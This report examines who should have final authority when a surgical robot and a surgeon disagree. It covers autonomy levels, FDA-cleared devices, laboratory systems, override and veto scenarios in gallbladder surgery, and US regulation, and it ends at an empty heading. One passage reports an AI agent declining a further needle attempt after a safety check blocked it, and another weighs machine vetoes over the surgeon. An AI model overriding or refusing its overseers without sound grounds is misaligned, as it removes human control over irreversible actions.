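# Who has final authority when a surgical robot and a surgeon disagree: writing the rule into regulatory guidelines

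## What surgical robots decide for themselves today

A surgical robot uses computer-controlled, motor-driven parts to hold, position or move instruments that enter a patient's body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, cleared the first one in 1993, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). That robot, AESOP, was an arm that held the surgeon's camera. Most surgical robots since then have left every choice to the surgeon.

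A minority of surgical robots make some decisions themselves. Some cut bone or aim a biopsy needle according to a plan their own software produced, and in laboratories robots have clipped, cut and cauterised tissue while the surgeon only watched. A robot that makes any of the decisions can choose something the surgeon would not have chosen. No known regulatory guideline states whose decision then prevails. Anyone writing one first needs to know which decisions robots make and which are left to people.

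### Teleoperation, near and far

In teleoperation, the surgeon works from a console and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements. The standard example is the da Vinci system, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* by Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026).

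Teleoperation is local when the console is in the operating room and remote when it is anywhere else. An operator controls the CorPath GRX, a robot for heart and blood-vessel procedures, with a joystick and a touch screen in a remote workspace. Distance adds a delay and a connection that can fail, but it does not by itself mean that the robot makes any decisions.

A human shape does not make a surgical robot autonomous. In July 2026 *Nature* published an account of two operations on live pigs using humanoid robots, which ABC7's *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026) reported as a world first. UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*, makes clear that surgeons controlled the robots. A surgeon sat at a console a few metres away, wearing glasses for depth vision, and the robot copied each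 hand movement, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz in *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti*. The two gallbladder removals took about 56 and 32 minutes at the console. In the second, some bile leaked and the liver bled a little, and the team controlled both. For a rule about disagreement, this counts as ordinary hand-guided surgery because the robot made no choice that the surgeon could dispute.

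### The scale from 0 to 5

Autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting a machine does without a person's input. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, divides it into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that researchers simplified this scheme into six levels of autonomy, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues based their version of the scale on earlier ones and on surgeons' comments.

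| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing, because there is no robot | Everything | Ordinary hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Supports or guides the surgeon's movements, for instance by filtering out tremor | Controls every movement directly and continuously | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Selects the action and supplies the details it needs | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
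| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Picks or revises a plan and approves it | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint surgery |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | No cleared robot |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation and copes with every complication | May intervene, but the robot needs no approval | None |

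At Level 2, the surgeon tells the robot where to cut. At Level 3, the software generates an initial plan and the surgeon responds to it. At Level 4, the surgeon does little beforehand beyond approving or rejecting the plan. A Level 4 robot may also prompt the surgeon to take over when its uncertainty passes a safe limit, although by definition it must be able to finish without help.

### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

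Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for clearances from January 2015 to December 2023. They screened 37,981 records, grouped the relevant ones into 49 robots, and rated each robot by its most autonomous function. Forty-two robots (86%) were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3.

Think Surgical's TSolution One uses software to plan a knee or hip procedure around the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Biobot's iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy, which the surgeon can change, and then positions the needle guide. Venus Concept's ARTAS iX tracks hair follicles on the scalp and harvests them for transplant. None of these three robots cuts soft tissue inside the abdomen, where organs shift and bleed.

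All seven robots above Level 1 rely on the surgeon to review the automated action or plan and decide whether the robot should carry it out. Lee and colleagues thought this safeguard was adequate for the robots then on sale but might be inadequate for more autonomous ones.

The levels are the research team's judgement and have no official standing. One author did the screening alone, relying partly on manufacturers' websites. Before its 2026 documents, the FDA preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it said, every cleared system needed the surgeon's direct and continuous control. A robot that mills a thigh bone while the surgeon watches does not fit that description well. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

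### Newer robots in the operating room

Devices cleared since then have added a little autonomy. Moon Surgical's Maestro system has two motorised arms that hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot feature finds the tip of an instrument in the video and moves the camera to follow it, while the surgeon stays in control, according to the device summary in Innolitics' *Machine learning methodology for tool tip identification*. The FDA cleared the commercial Maestro in June 2024, and it has been used on more than 1,100 patients, according to the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology. ScoPilot looks like Level 2 by Lee and colleagues' definitions, where they placed another robot with automated camera control.

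In a later clearance, the FDA accepted a plan that lets Moon Surgical keep changing ScoPilot's AI, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*. A surgeon may therefore work with a robot whose behaviour has changed since the last operation.

Elsewhere, robots have done more on patients, in narrow tasks. The review *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot, used by Guo and colleagues, that planned the position, angle and depth of implants from a scan, followed the patient's small head movements, drilled the sites and placed the implants. Horizon Surgical has begun testing a cataract robot in a first trial on people. Its AI identifies the tissues of the eye and helps to guide the arms, according to *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from ESCRS, Europe's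 society of cataract surgeons. Progress has been slower in spine surgery, where most robots hold a guide while the surgeon drills. The autonomous removal of bone from a vertebra described in *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* was done in cadavers.

### The research frontier

For several years the leading demonstration was STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot. In 2016 Shademan and colleagues reported that, under supervision, it had sewn pig intestine together with more even stitches than surgeons made by hand, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. The review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that a 2022 keyhole version did the same job in four live pigs and placed its needle more consistently than expert surgeons did. STAR relied on markers on the tissue, a special camera and hand-written planning rules, which restricted it to the task its engineers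 had prepared.

Later systems learn from recorded operations. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a learned system controlled a da Vinci robot during one phase of gallbladder removal, which involves closing two tubes with clips and cutting them. It completed all 17 steps of the phase on each of eight pig gallbladders, which had been removed from the animals and were not used in training.

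The design has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes the five latest camera frames and produces an instruction in ordinary English for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that marks whether a correction is needed. The lower layer receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the instruction for the step if it is off. It then uses that instruction and the camera images to generate about two seconds of arm movement.

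The robot learned to recover from mistakes through its training data. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) describes how demonstrators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. In one test, the clip applier reached for both tubes together, and the upper layer steered it back to one. In other runs, the robot corrected an overshoot with the clip applier and a failed grab at the gallbladder.

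*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the robot paused for someone to load fresh clips and to swap the clip applier for the cutter, a job a nurse normally does. The summary also reports that the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, and that its upper layer chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time.

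Eight successes in eight attempts are limited evidence of reliability. A system that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in seventeen, and the tests used organs on a bench, without the breathing and bleeding of a living patient. For a rule on final authority, it matters more that nobody approved the individual steps. The system's upper layer selected each one, and a person would intervene only if something looked wrong.

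The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) later tested a robot on live animals that held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels by itself. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues moved on to cutting. They recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during operations on four live rabbits and trained a policy, a program that turns camera images into movements, on 849 of those recordings. The policy then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits, including the final cut by electrosurgery, which uses a high-frequency current to heat tissue until it parts. Each run took 15 to 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a limiter on the robot's joints aborted the run just as the surgeon handed over control, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

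In the rabbit operations, it is unusually clear who decided what. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, could take it back at any moment, and pressed a key to signal the current phase of the operation to the policy. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the phase from video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the control steps. When the two differed, the surgeon's choice prevailed because the keypress replaced the software's output.

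The evidence for a more ambitious result is weaker, since it is a second-hand account of surgery on one animal. *No Hands on Deck*, by the patent firm Mewburn Ellis, says the Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder without human intervention. The robot reportedly got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and adjusted itself to finish the rest.

In an experiment on a mouse, an AI agent (a language model that can operate equipment) chose one of 19 gene therapies for epilepsy, worked out where in the brain to inject it and drove the needle, according to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*. A human surgeon opened the skull. A veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held a switch that cut power to the motors. Partway through, a safety check blocked a movement to a point 34 mm along an axis that reached only 30 mm. The operator reset the zero point and asked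 for another attempt, after which the agent declined to try a third time. The refusal was justified, because someone had moved the rig by hand during a pause and the controller had lost track of its position. The account comes from the head of the company that ran the experiment, so it proves little about how often such a system would be right, but it does show that refusal by a machine is already a practical issue.

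Public money is also funding much more ambitious robots. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) awarded up to $12 million for a robot that would perform an entire operation alone, according to Vanderbilt University's *Quest to develop fully autonomous surgical robot attracts award* (2024). Its newer programme, Autonomous Interventions and Robotics, commits up to $175.3 million over five years. MedTech Dive lists awards of up to $33.7 million to Philips, $32 million to Magnendo and $31.1 million to Siemens Healthineers for robots that work inside blood vessels. ARPA-H expects fully autonomous procedures after 60 months, in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. One aim is to treat strokes anywhere in the United States, which would include hospitals where nobody on site could do the procedure by hand.

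### Autonomy, authority, responsibility and liability

People often confuse four ideas when they discuss surgical robots, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion. Moon Surgical's chief executive, for example, praised ScoPilot, a feature that moves the camera without the surgeon's hand on it, for "making the surgeon more autonomous".

Autonomy, as measured on the 0-to-5 scale, describes what a machine does unaided. The SRT-H system, for example, picked each next step by itself. Authority is the recognised right to decide what happens next, whoever or whatever carries it out. In the mouse experiment, the veterinarian had authority over every irreversible step, though the agent had chosen the drug and the target. Responsibility is the professional duty to answer for a decision. A surgeon who approves a bone-milling plan must be able to explain that approval to the patient and to colleagues,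 even if the robot cut exactly as planned. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. If a faulty motor makes the milling arm drift, a court may order the manufacturer to pay, although the surgeon had authority throughout.

A rule about disagreement also needs to define supervised autonomy, override and safe state. The milling robot works under supervised autonomy when it cuts while the surgeon watches, ready to intervene. (Some versions of the scale use that name only for Level 3, but a surgeon can supervise a Level 2 waterjet in the same way.) If the surgeon stops the robot or replaces its action, that is an override. The robot then has to go to a safe state, which depends on the task at that moment. Holding still may be right for a bone cutter, but a robot clamping an artery should keep the clamp closed, and in other cases the instrument should withdraw.

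A handover is the passing of control from robot to surgeon or back, as when the surgeon in Yee and colleagues' study gave the policy control of the instruments. In a machine-initiated transfer, the machine takes control without the person's consent once preset conditions are met. A machine veto is the robot's power to refuse or halt an action the surgeon has commanded. The agent's refusal to move the needle again is a laboratory example. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. For example, a surgeon may see the cutter heading for healthy bone but let it run because the plan looked right on the screen.

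A robot's level of autonomy does not determine who has final authority when it and the surgeon disagree. Lee and colleagues' definitions let the surgeon supervise at every level and intervene even at Level 5, but they do not specify whether the robot must obey or how quickly. In current practice, according to the review *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, surgeons keep primary authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. This arrangement reflects how hospitals use today's robots, and it could stay the same if a robot moved to a higher level. Even at Level 1, some robots limit the surgeon's movements, and some of these block a movement outright.

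Experts disagree about which level of autonomy some surgical robots have. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. Lee and colleagues put robots under continuous surgeon control at Level 1, yet *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* rates most commercial systems at Level 0. If a guideline gave the robot the final decision from Level 4 upwards, the same milling robot would have final authority under the *Surgery 4.0* classification but not under Lee and colleagues' classification.

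## Listing the disagreements the rule must settle

A rule that the surgeon always prevails is easy to apply when the robot is cutting and the surgeon wants it to stop, because obeying the surgeon makes the machine stand still. The rule is harder to apply when the robot has halted because of a fault and the surgeon wants it to continue, since a possibly faulty machine would then be moving inside a patient.

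The rule must address at least five situations separately. They differ in how long the surgeon has to decide, whether stopping is safe, and what the dispute is about. The surgeon and the robot may disagree about a fact, such as which tube is which, about which of them would do the next step better, or about what the patient would want, such as whether to accept a larger incision in return for a lower risk of injury. More evidence can settle a dispute about fact, and past results help with one about skill, but neither can establish what the patient would want.

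| Situation | Time to decide | Is stopping safe? | Usual subject of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two read the anatomy differently before anyone acts | Minutes | Yes | Fact |
| The robot proposes a step and the surgeon rejects it | Minutes, or days if the plan comes before the operation | Yes | Skill or the patient's wishes, sometimes fact |
| The robot is acting and the surgeon wants it to stop | Seconds or less | Usually, but not halfway through closing a vessel | Fact or skill |
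| The robot stops and the surgeon wants it to go on | Minutes if the patient is stable | It has already stopped, and the risk lies in staying stopped | Fact (is the fault real?) or skill |
| The surgeon commands a movement and the robot blocks it | Seconds to minutes | Usually, unless the movement was meant to control bleeding | Fact |

These are rough judgements for a stable patient. Heavy bleeding shortens all the times and can make any pause dangerous.

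### The example: two tubes under the liver

A single gallbladder removal can produce all five disagreements. The gallbladder stores bile from the liver and empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main channel that carries bile to the intestine. Below that junction, the channel is called the common bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery beside it but leaves the common bile duct intact.

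Confusing the two ducts during this routine operation can seriously injure the patient. A clip across the common bile duct makes bile back up into the liver, and the patient becomes jaundiced. A cut lets bile leak into the abdomen, and repairing it usually takes major surgery. Some patients suffer lasting liver damage, and some die.

The mistake is also easy to make, because inflammation can stick the ducts together and traction on the gallbladder can line them up so that they look like one tube. Surgeons who cut the wrong duct have usually mistaken it for the right one. A rule therefore cannot assume that the surgeon has read the anatomy correctly, or that the robot has, particularly if it was trained on recordings of surgeons.

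Suppose a robot labels a tube as the cystic duct and prepares to clip it, but the surgeon thinks it is the common bile duct. The case is hypothetical. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* lists gallbladder removal among the common uses of robotically-assisted devices, but surgeons control those devices directly, and SRT-H has placed clips by itself only in the laboratory.

### The two read the anatomy differently before anyone acts

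At first the disagreement appears only as a label on a screen. The clip applier has not moved and the patient is stable, so the surgeon can spend several minutes collecting new evidence. The surgeon can clear away fat and scar tissue until exactly two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder, inject dye into the ducts and take an X-ray, or ask a colleague to look. Injecting the dye requires nicking the tube in question, but a nick is far easier to repair than a duct cut in two.

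If the anatomy stays unclear, the surgeon can leave part of the gallbladder behind or switch to open surgery. Those choices involve the patient's wishes as well as the facts. There is enough time here for a rule to require a check before either the surgeon or the robot proceeds.

Robots that cut bone already have such checks, because their software must match a scan to the patient on the table. With Mako, a knee and hip robot from the US company Stryker, the surgeon touches several points on the bone so that a camera system can track it. Stryker's *Mako TKA Surgical Guide* (2016) also has the surgeon fix a small metal divot in the bone, called a checkpoint, to confirm that the tracking markers have not shifted since then. Without that check, a shifted marker could put the planned cut in the wrong place while the picture on the screen still looked normal. A bile duct is harder to check this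 way because it stretches and moves as the surgeon works.

### The robot proposes a step and the surgeon rejects it

Manufacturers have mostly settled this situation in the surgeon's favour. HYDROS, a waterjet robot for the prostate, has an optional AI feature that marks four landmarks on the ultrasound image, including where cutting should start and end. The surgeon can move them, according to Innolitics. Mako's software starts from default angles and depths for the implant. Under Stryker's guide, the surgeon can change these to suit the patient and has "final decision authority" over which patients have the procedure. However, the software will not accept thigh and shin components whose sizes do not fit together.

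A surgeon may also reject a robot's proposal because of what the patient wants, even when the two agree about the anatomy. In prostate surgery, where the cutting ends can affect whether a man still ejaculates normally. In the trial behind the FDA's decision on AquaBeam, 11.3% of sexually active men had persistent retrograde ejaculation, in which semen passes into the bladder, compared with 36.4% after the standard operation (Innolitics, *AQUABEAM System*, 2017). Some men may accept that risk for a stronger flow of urine, and others may refuse it. Software that finds the edges of the prostate doesn't have the patient's preference unless someone enters it, so a surgeon who moves a landmark may be acting on what the patient said weeks earlier.

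In the gallbladder case, the robot proposes the clip and the surgeon refuses. The refusal is safe for the moment because nothing has touched the duct, but the rule must also cover what the robot does next. A system like SRT-H could choose the same clip again seconds later unless its designers make it store the refusal.

### The robot is acting and the surgeon wants it to stop

This situation already arises with robots that carry out a plan by themselves. ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot, cut a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant from a plan the surgeon had made on a scan. According to *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016), a surgeon who used the robot set its main safety requirements, one of which was that the surgeon must be in charge at all times. In practice, the system had to report its status promptly, and the surgeon had to be able to stop its motion at any moment. The controls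 were a five-button handset that included emergency pause and emergency stop buttons. Engineers also limited the arm's speed and torque so that staff would have time to stop it before it did harm.

The TSolution One, which mills bone in the same general way, has a handset with a mechanically latched stop button, according to Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019). The button stays down until someone releases it.

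The AquaBeam robot cuts soft tissue with a water jet. The surgeon sets the angles and depth on a live ultrasound image and presses a foot pedal to start the jet. Motors then move the nozzle along the planned path while a screen shows the progress of the cut. Buttons on the motor unit raise or lower the pump's power, so the surgeon can weaken the jet as well as stop it. In the trial, cutting took 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 27.4 minutes for the standard operation. A surgeon who doubts the plan halfway through therefore has about two minutes before the robot finishes.

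For this type of device, the FDA requires training in "how to override or stop resection", but its conditions set no maximum time between the surgeon's command and the end of cutting. The agency's category for robots that mill the thigh bone, reproduced in Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, refers to movements carried out "under user supervision" without defining what the supervisor must be able to do.

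If the gallbladder robot starts towards the disputed tube, the effect of a stop depends on its timing. Before the jaws close, the robot can hold still. After the clip closes, a stop still prevents the cut, and the surgeon may be able to remove the clip, though it may have bruised the duct. Halfway through the cut, a stop limits the damage but leaves a leak. If the tube turns out to be the artery, stopping then leaves it bleeding, and someone has to close it at once. The right safe state changes within a few seconds, and the surgeon needs some of that time to react.

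Another argument is that, in some emergencies, the surgeon should not be able to interrupt the robot at all. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, says an autonomous system might respond to sudden bleeding faster and more precisely than a person. It asks whether safety would then require including a human in the decision or excluding one. This argument depends on the robot being better at controlling bleeding, and neither ROBODOC nor the devices now in use provide evidence of that, since they cut according to a plan.

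### The robot stops and the surgeon wants it to go on

ROBODOC's designers let the surgeon stop the robot at any time, but they also made it stop by itself. A sensor measured the force on the cutter. At 1.5 kilograms of force, the robot halted and switched the cutter off. At 3 kilograms, the system shut off power to both the arm and the cutter. The software also checked that the cutter's tip stayed within a permitted volume, with a 3 mm margin. Jung notes that this volume was independent of the file containing the cutting path, so an error in that file would not automatically change the limit.

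A surgeon might think such a stop unnecessary, for example because hard bone could explain a high force. The dispute is then about fact, and someone has to find out whether the robot has detected a real problem. The TSolution One handles one version of this by having the surgeon remove the reason for the stop. If the bone moves, the robot halts, and the surgeon re-establishes the bone's position before resuming, according to HospiMedica's *Robotic Platform Automates TKR Bone Preparation*.

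In November 2023 the maker of CORI, a robotic drill for knee surgery, warned hospitals that users might be unable to clear error messages about a disconnected drill. According to the FDA recall notice, hospitals were advised to keep a backup instrument tray available and be prepared to finish by hand. Finishing by hand works for a knee because the surgeon is standing beside it with the bone exposed. It would work less well if the surgeon were at a remote console, or if nobody in the room could do the operation by hand.

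Suppose the dye X-ray shows that the gallbladder robot was right and the tube is the cystic duct. The surgeon lets the robot proceed. It places one clip, then halts when blood covers the camera. The surgeon can still see well enough and wants the second clip placed. If the blood is only oozing, there is time to rinse the lens and let the robot reassess. If the artery is open, the surgeon needs the robot to continue or needs immediate control of the instruments. A clause that covers only the surgeon's power to stop the robot would not help, because the robot has already stopped.

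### The surgeon commands a movement and the robot blocks it

Knee robots with boundaries routinely limit where the surgeon can cut. With Mako, the surgeon and the robotic arm both hold the saw. When the surgeon presses the trigger near the knee, the arm brings the blade into line with the planned cut at about 20 mm from the bone. In cutting mode, the saw has power and the arm keeps it within the boundary. If the leg or a tracking marker moves too fast, the system cuts power to the saw, sounds a warning and releases the boundary until the leg is steady.

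The surgeon can also release the boundary by choosing free mode, but the system cuts power to the saw before it frees the arm, so the surgeon cannot use this mode to push a running blade past the limit. Stryker's *Mako System User Guide* gives a procedure for cutting freehand if the arm fails. Someone must press the emergency stop, which locks the arm's joints, then lift a cover and press an override button. The surgeon can then run the cutting handpiece from a foot pedal.

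If the surgeon strays onto bone that should stay, CORI pulls the spinning cutter back inside a guard or limits its speed. The surgeon can disable both controls and carry on with an ordinary drill guided by the screen, according to Innolitics' *REAL INTELLIGENCE™ CORI™* (2026). With Mako, the surgeon has to stop cutting first. The FDA has cleared both systems for knee replacement, so surgeons already work under two different rules for the same disagreement.

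A surgeon may not realize that the robot is blocking a movement. The Johner Institute warns that robots can apply force to the instrument both to convey the feel of the tissue and to steer the surgeon's hand. If the two overlap, the surgeon may be unable to tell whether the resistance comes from the patient or the robot, and so may not know that there is a disagreement to settle with an override.

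In the gallbladder case, the surgeon might take the controls before any X-ray and move to clip the neighbouring tube, convinced that it is the true cystic duct. The robot has labelled that tube as the common bile duct and will not close the jaws. This machine veto saves the duct if the surgeon is wrong, but otherwise it delays a correct step, which does little harm to a stable patient and could seriously harm one who is bleeding.

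The knee robots are a simpler case than the gallbladder robot because their boundary comes from a plan that the surgeon reviewed. When Mako resists the surgeon's movement of the saw, it is enforcing the surgeon's own earlier decision. The gallbladder robot would be enforcing its own interpretation of the camera image, which the surgeon had never accepted.

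## Finding out what the law already fixes

A surgeon using Mako must stop cutting before leaving the boundary, while a surgeon using CORI can switch the boundary off and keep cutting. The FDA could clear both because the test under US law is whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and much of the design of such controls is left to the manufacturer. US law does not give final authority to either the surgeon or the robot. European Union law comes closer to settling the question, with an article on overriding and stopping AI systems, but that article will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

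### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), slides from the agency's device centre, lists the routes to market. Low-risk devices (Class I) need only meet general controls, such as registration. Moderate-risk devices (Class II) must also meet special controls, which are binding conditions for one type of device. High-risk devices (Class III) usually need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

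Most Class II devices take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. They may differ technically if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If a moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category with its own special controls. Later devices can then use the first one as their predicate.

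Robots like da Vinci entered this system when the FDA found them equivalent to devices that hold a laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery, according to the agency's discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015). The FDA treated the robots as surgical tools and looked for evidence that they could grasp, cut and dissect tissue and stop bleeding. Nobody had to test whether they could make surgical decisions, because the surgeon made them all.

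That comparison would be hard to extend to a robot that chooses which duct to clip, because a camera holder can't clip the wrong duct. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may change a device's class, so a Class II device may then need premarket approval. The slides give no threshold, but their examples include Moon Surgical's automatic camera tracking, which the FDA cleared through 510(k), so a little autonomy need not change the class.

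Special controls are the nearest thing in US law to a rule on overrides. For example, the FDA requires AquaBeam users to learn how to stop or override the cutting. The agency set other special controls in 2024, when it created a category for MIRA, a miniature surgical robot from Virtual Incision. According to Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024), users must complete training specific to the device, and the manufacturer must show through user testing that the robot's controls support safe use in every setting where people will use it. Surgeons and the manufacturer could meet these requirements without anyone having decided what happens if the robot refuses a command.

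Special controls appeal to someone drafting a rule because they bind every manufacturer of that type of device, whereas FDA guidance binds nobody. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, the agency's guidance on automated treatment devices, opens with the usual statement that it represents current thinking and does not bind the FDA or the public.

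### Why the FDA does not tell surgeons what to do

Congress has limited the FDA's authority over a surgeon's decisions. Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides that nothing in the Act shall "limit or interfere with the authority of a health care practitioner" to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition, within a legitimate professional relationship. On its public page about computer-assisted surgery, the FDA says more loosely that it generally does not regulate the practice of medicine.

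The agency doesn't supervise or accredit surgeons' training either. It makes sure that manufacturers have adequate training programmes, but manufacturers, physicians and hospitals develop and run the training. Hospitals are expected to check that surgeons have the right credentials for the robot.

Section 1006 protects the surgeon from interference by the FDA, but it does not give the surgeon final authority over the robot. A surgeon may choose whether to use Mako, but its saw loses power when the surgeon releases the boundary. The FDA can clear a device with such a limit without interfering in medical practice, because the limit is part of the product.

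A drafter should word any clause meant for the FDA as a requirement for the product. "The device must stop cutting within a stated time of the surgeon's command" is such a requirement, and the agency can impose it on the manufacturer. "The surgeon must get a second opinion before overriding a warning" governs how a doctor practises, so it would have to come from a hospital, a state medical board or a professional body. Labelling lies between the two, since the FDA can require instructions that explain how an override works and when the manufacturer expects surgeons to need it. Product liability law separately decides who pays for harm afterwards.

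US law uses the clinician's judgement as a dividing line in one place, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some decision-support software from the FDA's authority over medical devices. According to Agler, the software must not process medical images or signals from the body. It must display or analyse medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. Software that fails any of these conditions remains a device.

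The gallbladder robot's label on a tube would not meet the conditions, because the robot analyzes camera images. The FDA could therefore regulate the label even if the surgeon were free to ignore it. The condition about independent review is still worth borrowing, because a surgeon who sees only the words "cystic duct" on a screen has little basis for deciding whether to disagree.

### Direct human control

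For years the FDA avoided the question of disagreement between surgeon and robot by its choice of words. Its 2015 paper adopted a definition of a robot as a programmable machine with "a degree of autonomy" and concluded that no surgical robot on the market performed keyhole surgery tasks autonomously. The paper stated that it did not set policy or convey the agency's formal views.

The FDA expresses the same idea on its public page, where in June 2026 it still told patients that such a device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". Two months later, Agler listed robotic surgical systems with autonomous assistance features as examples of autonomous medical devices.

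These statements describe products and do not prohibit anything, as the cleared bone-milling robots show. But the description partly served as a rule, because nobody needs to say whose decision prevails when the machine only copies the surgeon's hands. That question arises as soon as a machine does more than copy them.

### The September 2026 draft guidance

On 24 September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a robotically-assisted surgical device, according to the agency's list of updates, *CDRH New* (2026). *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a commentary by Medmarc, which insures medical-device companies, describes it as apparently the device centre's first formal guidance on the subject. The agency had been clearing these robots for more than thirty years by then.

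The 50-page draft's topics include the system's stability, latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Latency is the delay between the surgeon's command and the instrument's response. The FDA pointed out in 2015 that even a small delay can affect whether a surgeon can complete a task.

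A drafter could add much of an override rule under these headings. A maximum stopping time would fit under latency, and a requirement to hold a clamp closed after a stop would fit under motion control. Labelling could list the movements the robot will block, and training could include practice in taking over. The headings do not settle whether the surgeon may override a block or restart a robot that has halted.

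The draft's scope is the bigger difficulty. According to Medmarc, the draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes remotely teleoperated systems, autonomous robotic systems, and catheters that help place devices inside the body. The FDA adds that some of the draft's recommendations may still be relevant to the remote and autonomous systems.

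A bone-milling robot is hard to place in this scheme. The surgeon's supervision suggests that it belongs, but the robot cuts by itself and nobody moves the cutter from a console, which suggests that it doesn't. A da Vinci with an added feature for placing clips autonomously would be even harder to place, because the same machine would be teleoperated for most of the operation and autonomous for a few seconds. If the exclusion applies to the whole machine, adding that one feature removes the robot from the guidance. If it applies only to the feature, the guidance covers the rest of the operation but not the seconds when the robot and surgeon are most likely to disagree.

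Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA for changes on other matters: fewer cybersecurity demands, consistency with the agency's other guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). Surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

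### The December 2026 workshop

On the day it published the draft, the FDA announced a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots the draft excluded, those with autonomous or remote capabilities. In the notice, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, health care providers, patients and the general public. It said it wanted to learn about users' experience and exchange ideas that could help it weigh benefits and risks.

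(The notice also carries a banner explaining that federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", under Executive Order 14434. The terms mean the same thing on FDA pages, and "AI" is used here for both.)

Medmarc lists the workshop's planned subjects as terminology, key technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including policy for products still in development. Terminology matters because, as the bone-milling example shows, nobody can say which robots a clause covers until the agency has decided what "autonomous" means. Final authority was not listed separately, though it would fit under technical considerations or policy. The workshop can't settle who has final authority, because workshops don't produce rules.

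The FDA has one final guidance on machines that treat patients without a clinician approving each change. It covers closed-loop devices, which measure something in the patient and adjust treatment in response, as some ventilators do. When the guidance was still a draft, RAPS reported the agency's warning that reducing the clinician's involvement can introduce new hazards. The FDA asked manufacturers to consider what a false reading would do and whether delays inside the system could make it unsafe. Both questions also apply to surgery. Blood on the lens can cause a false reading, and a two-second burst of planned movement creates a delay in which the robot may be acting on an outdated image.

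### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

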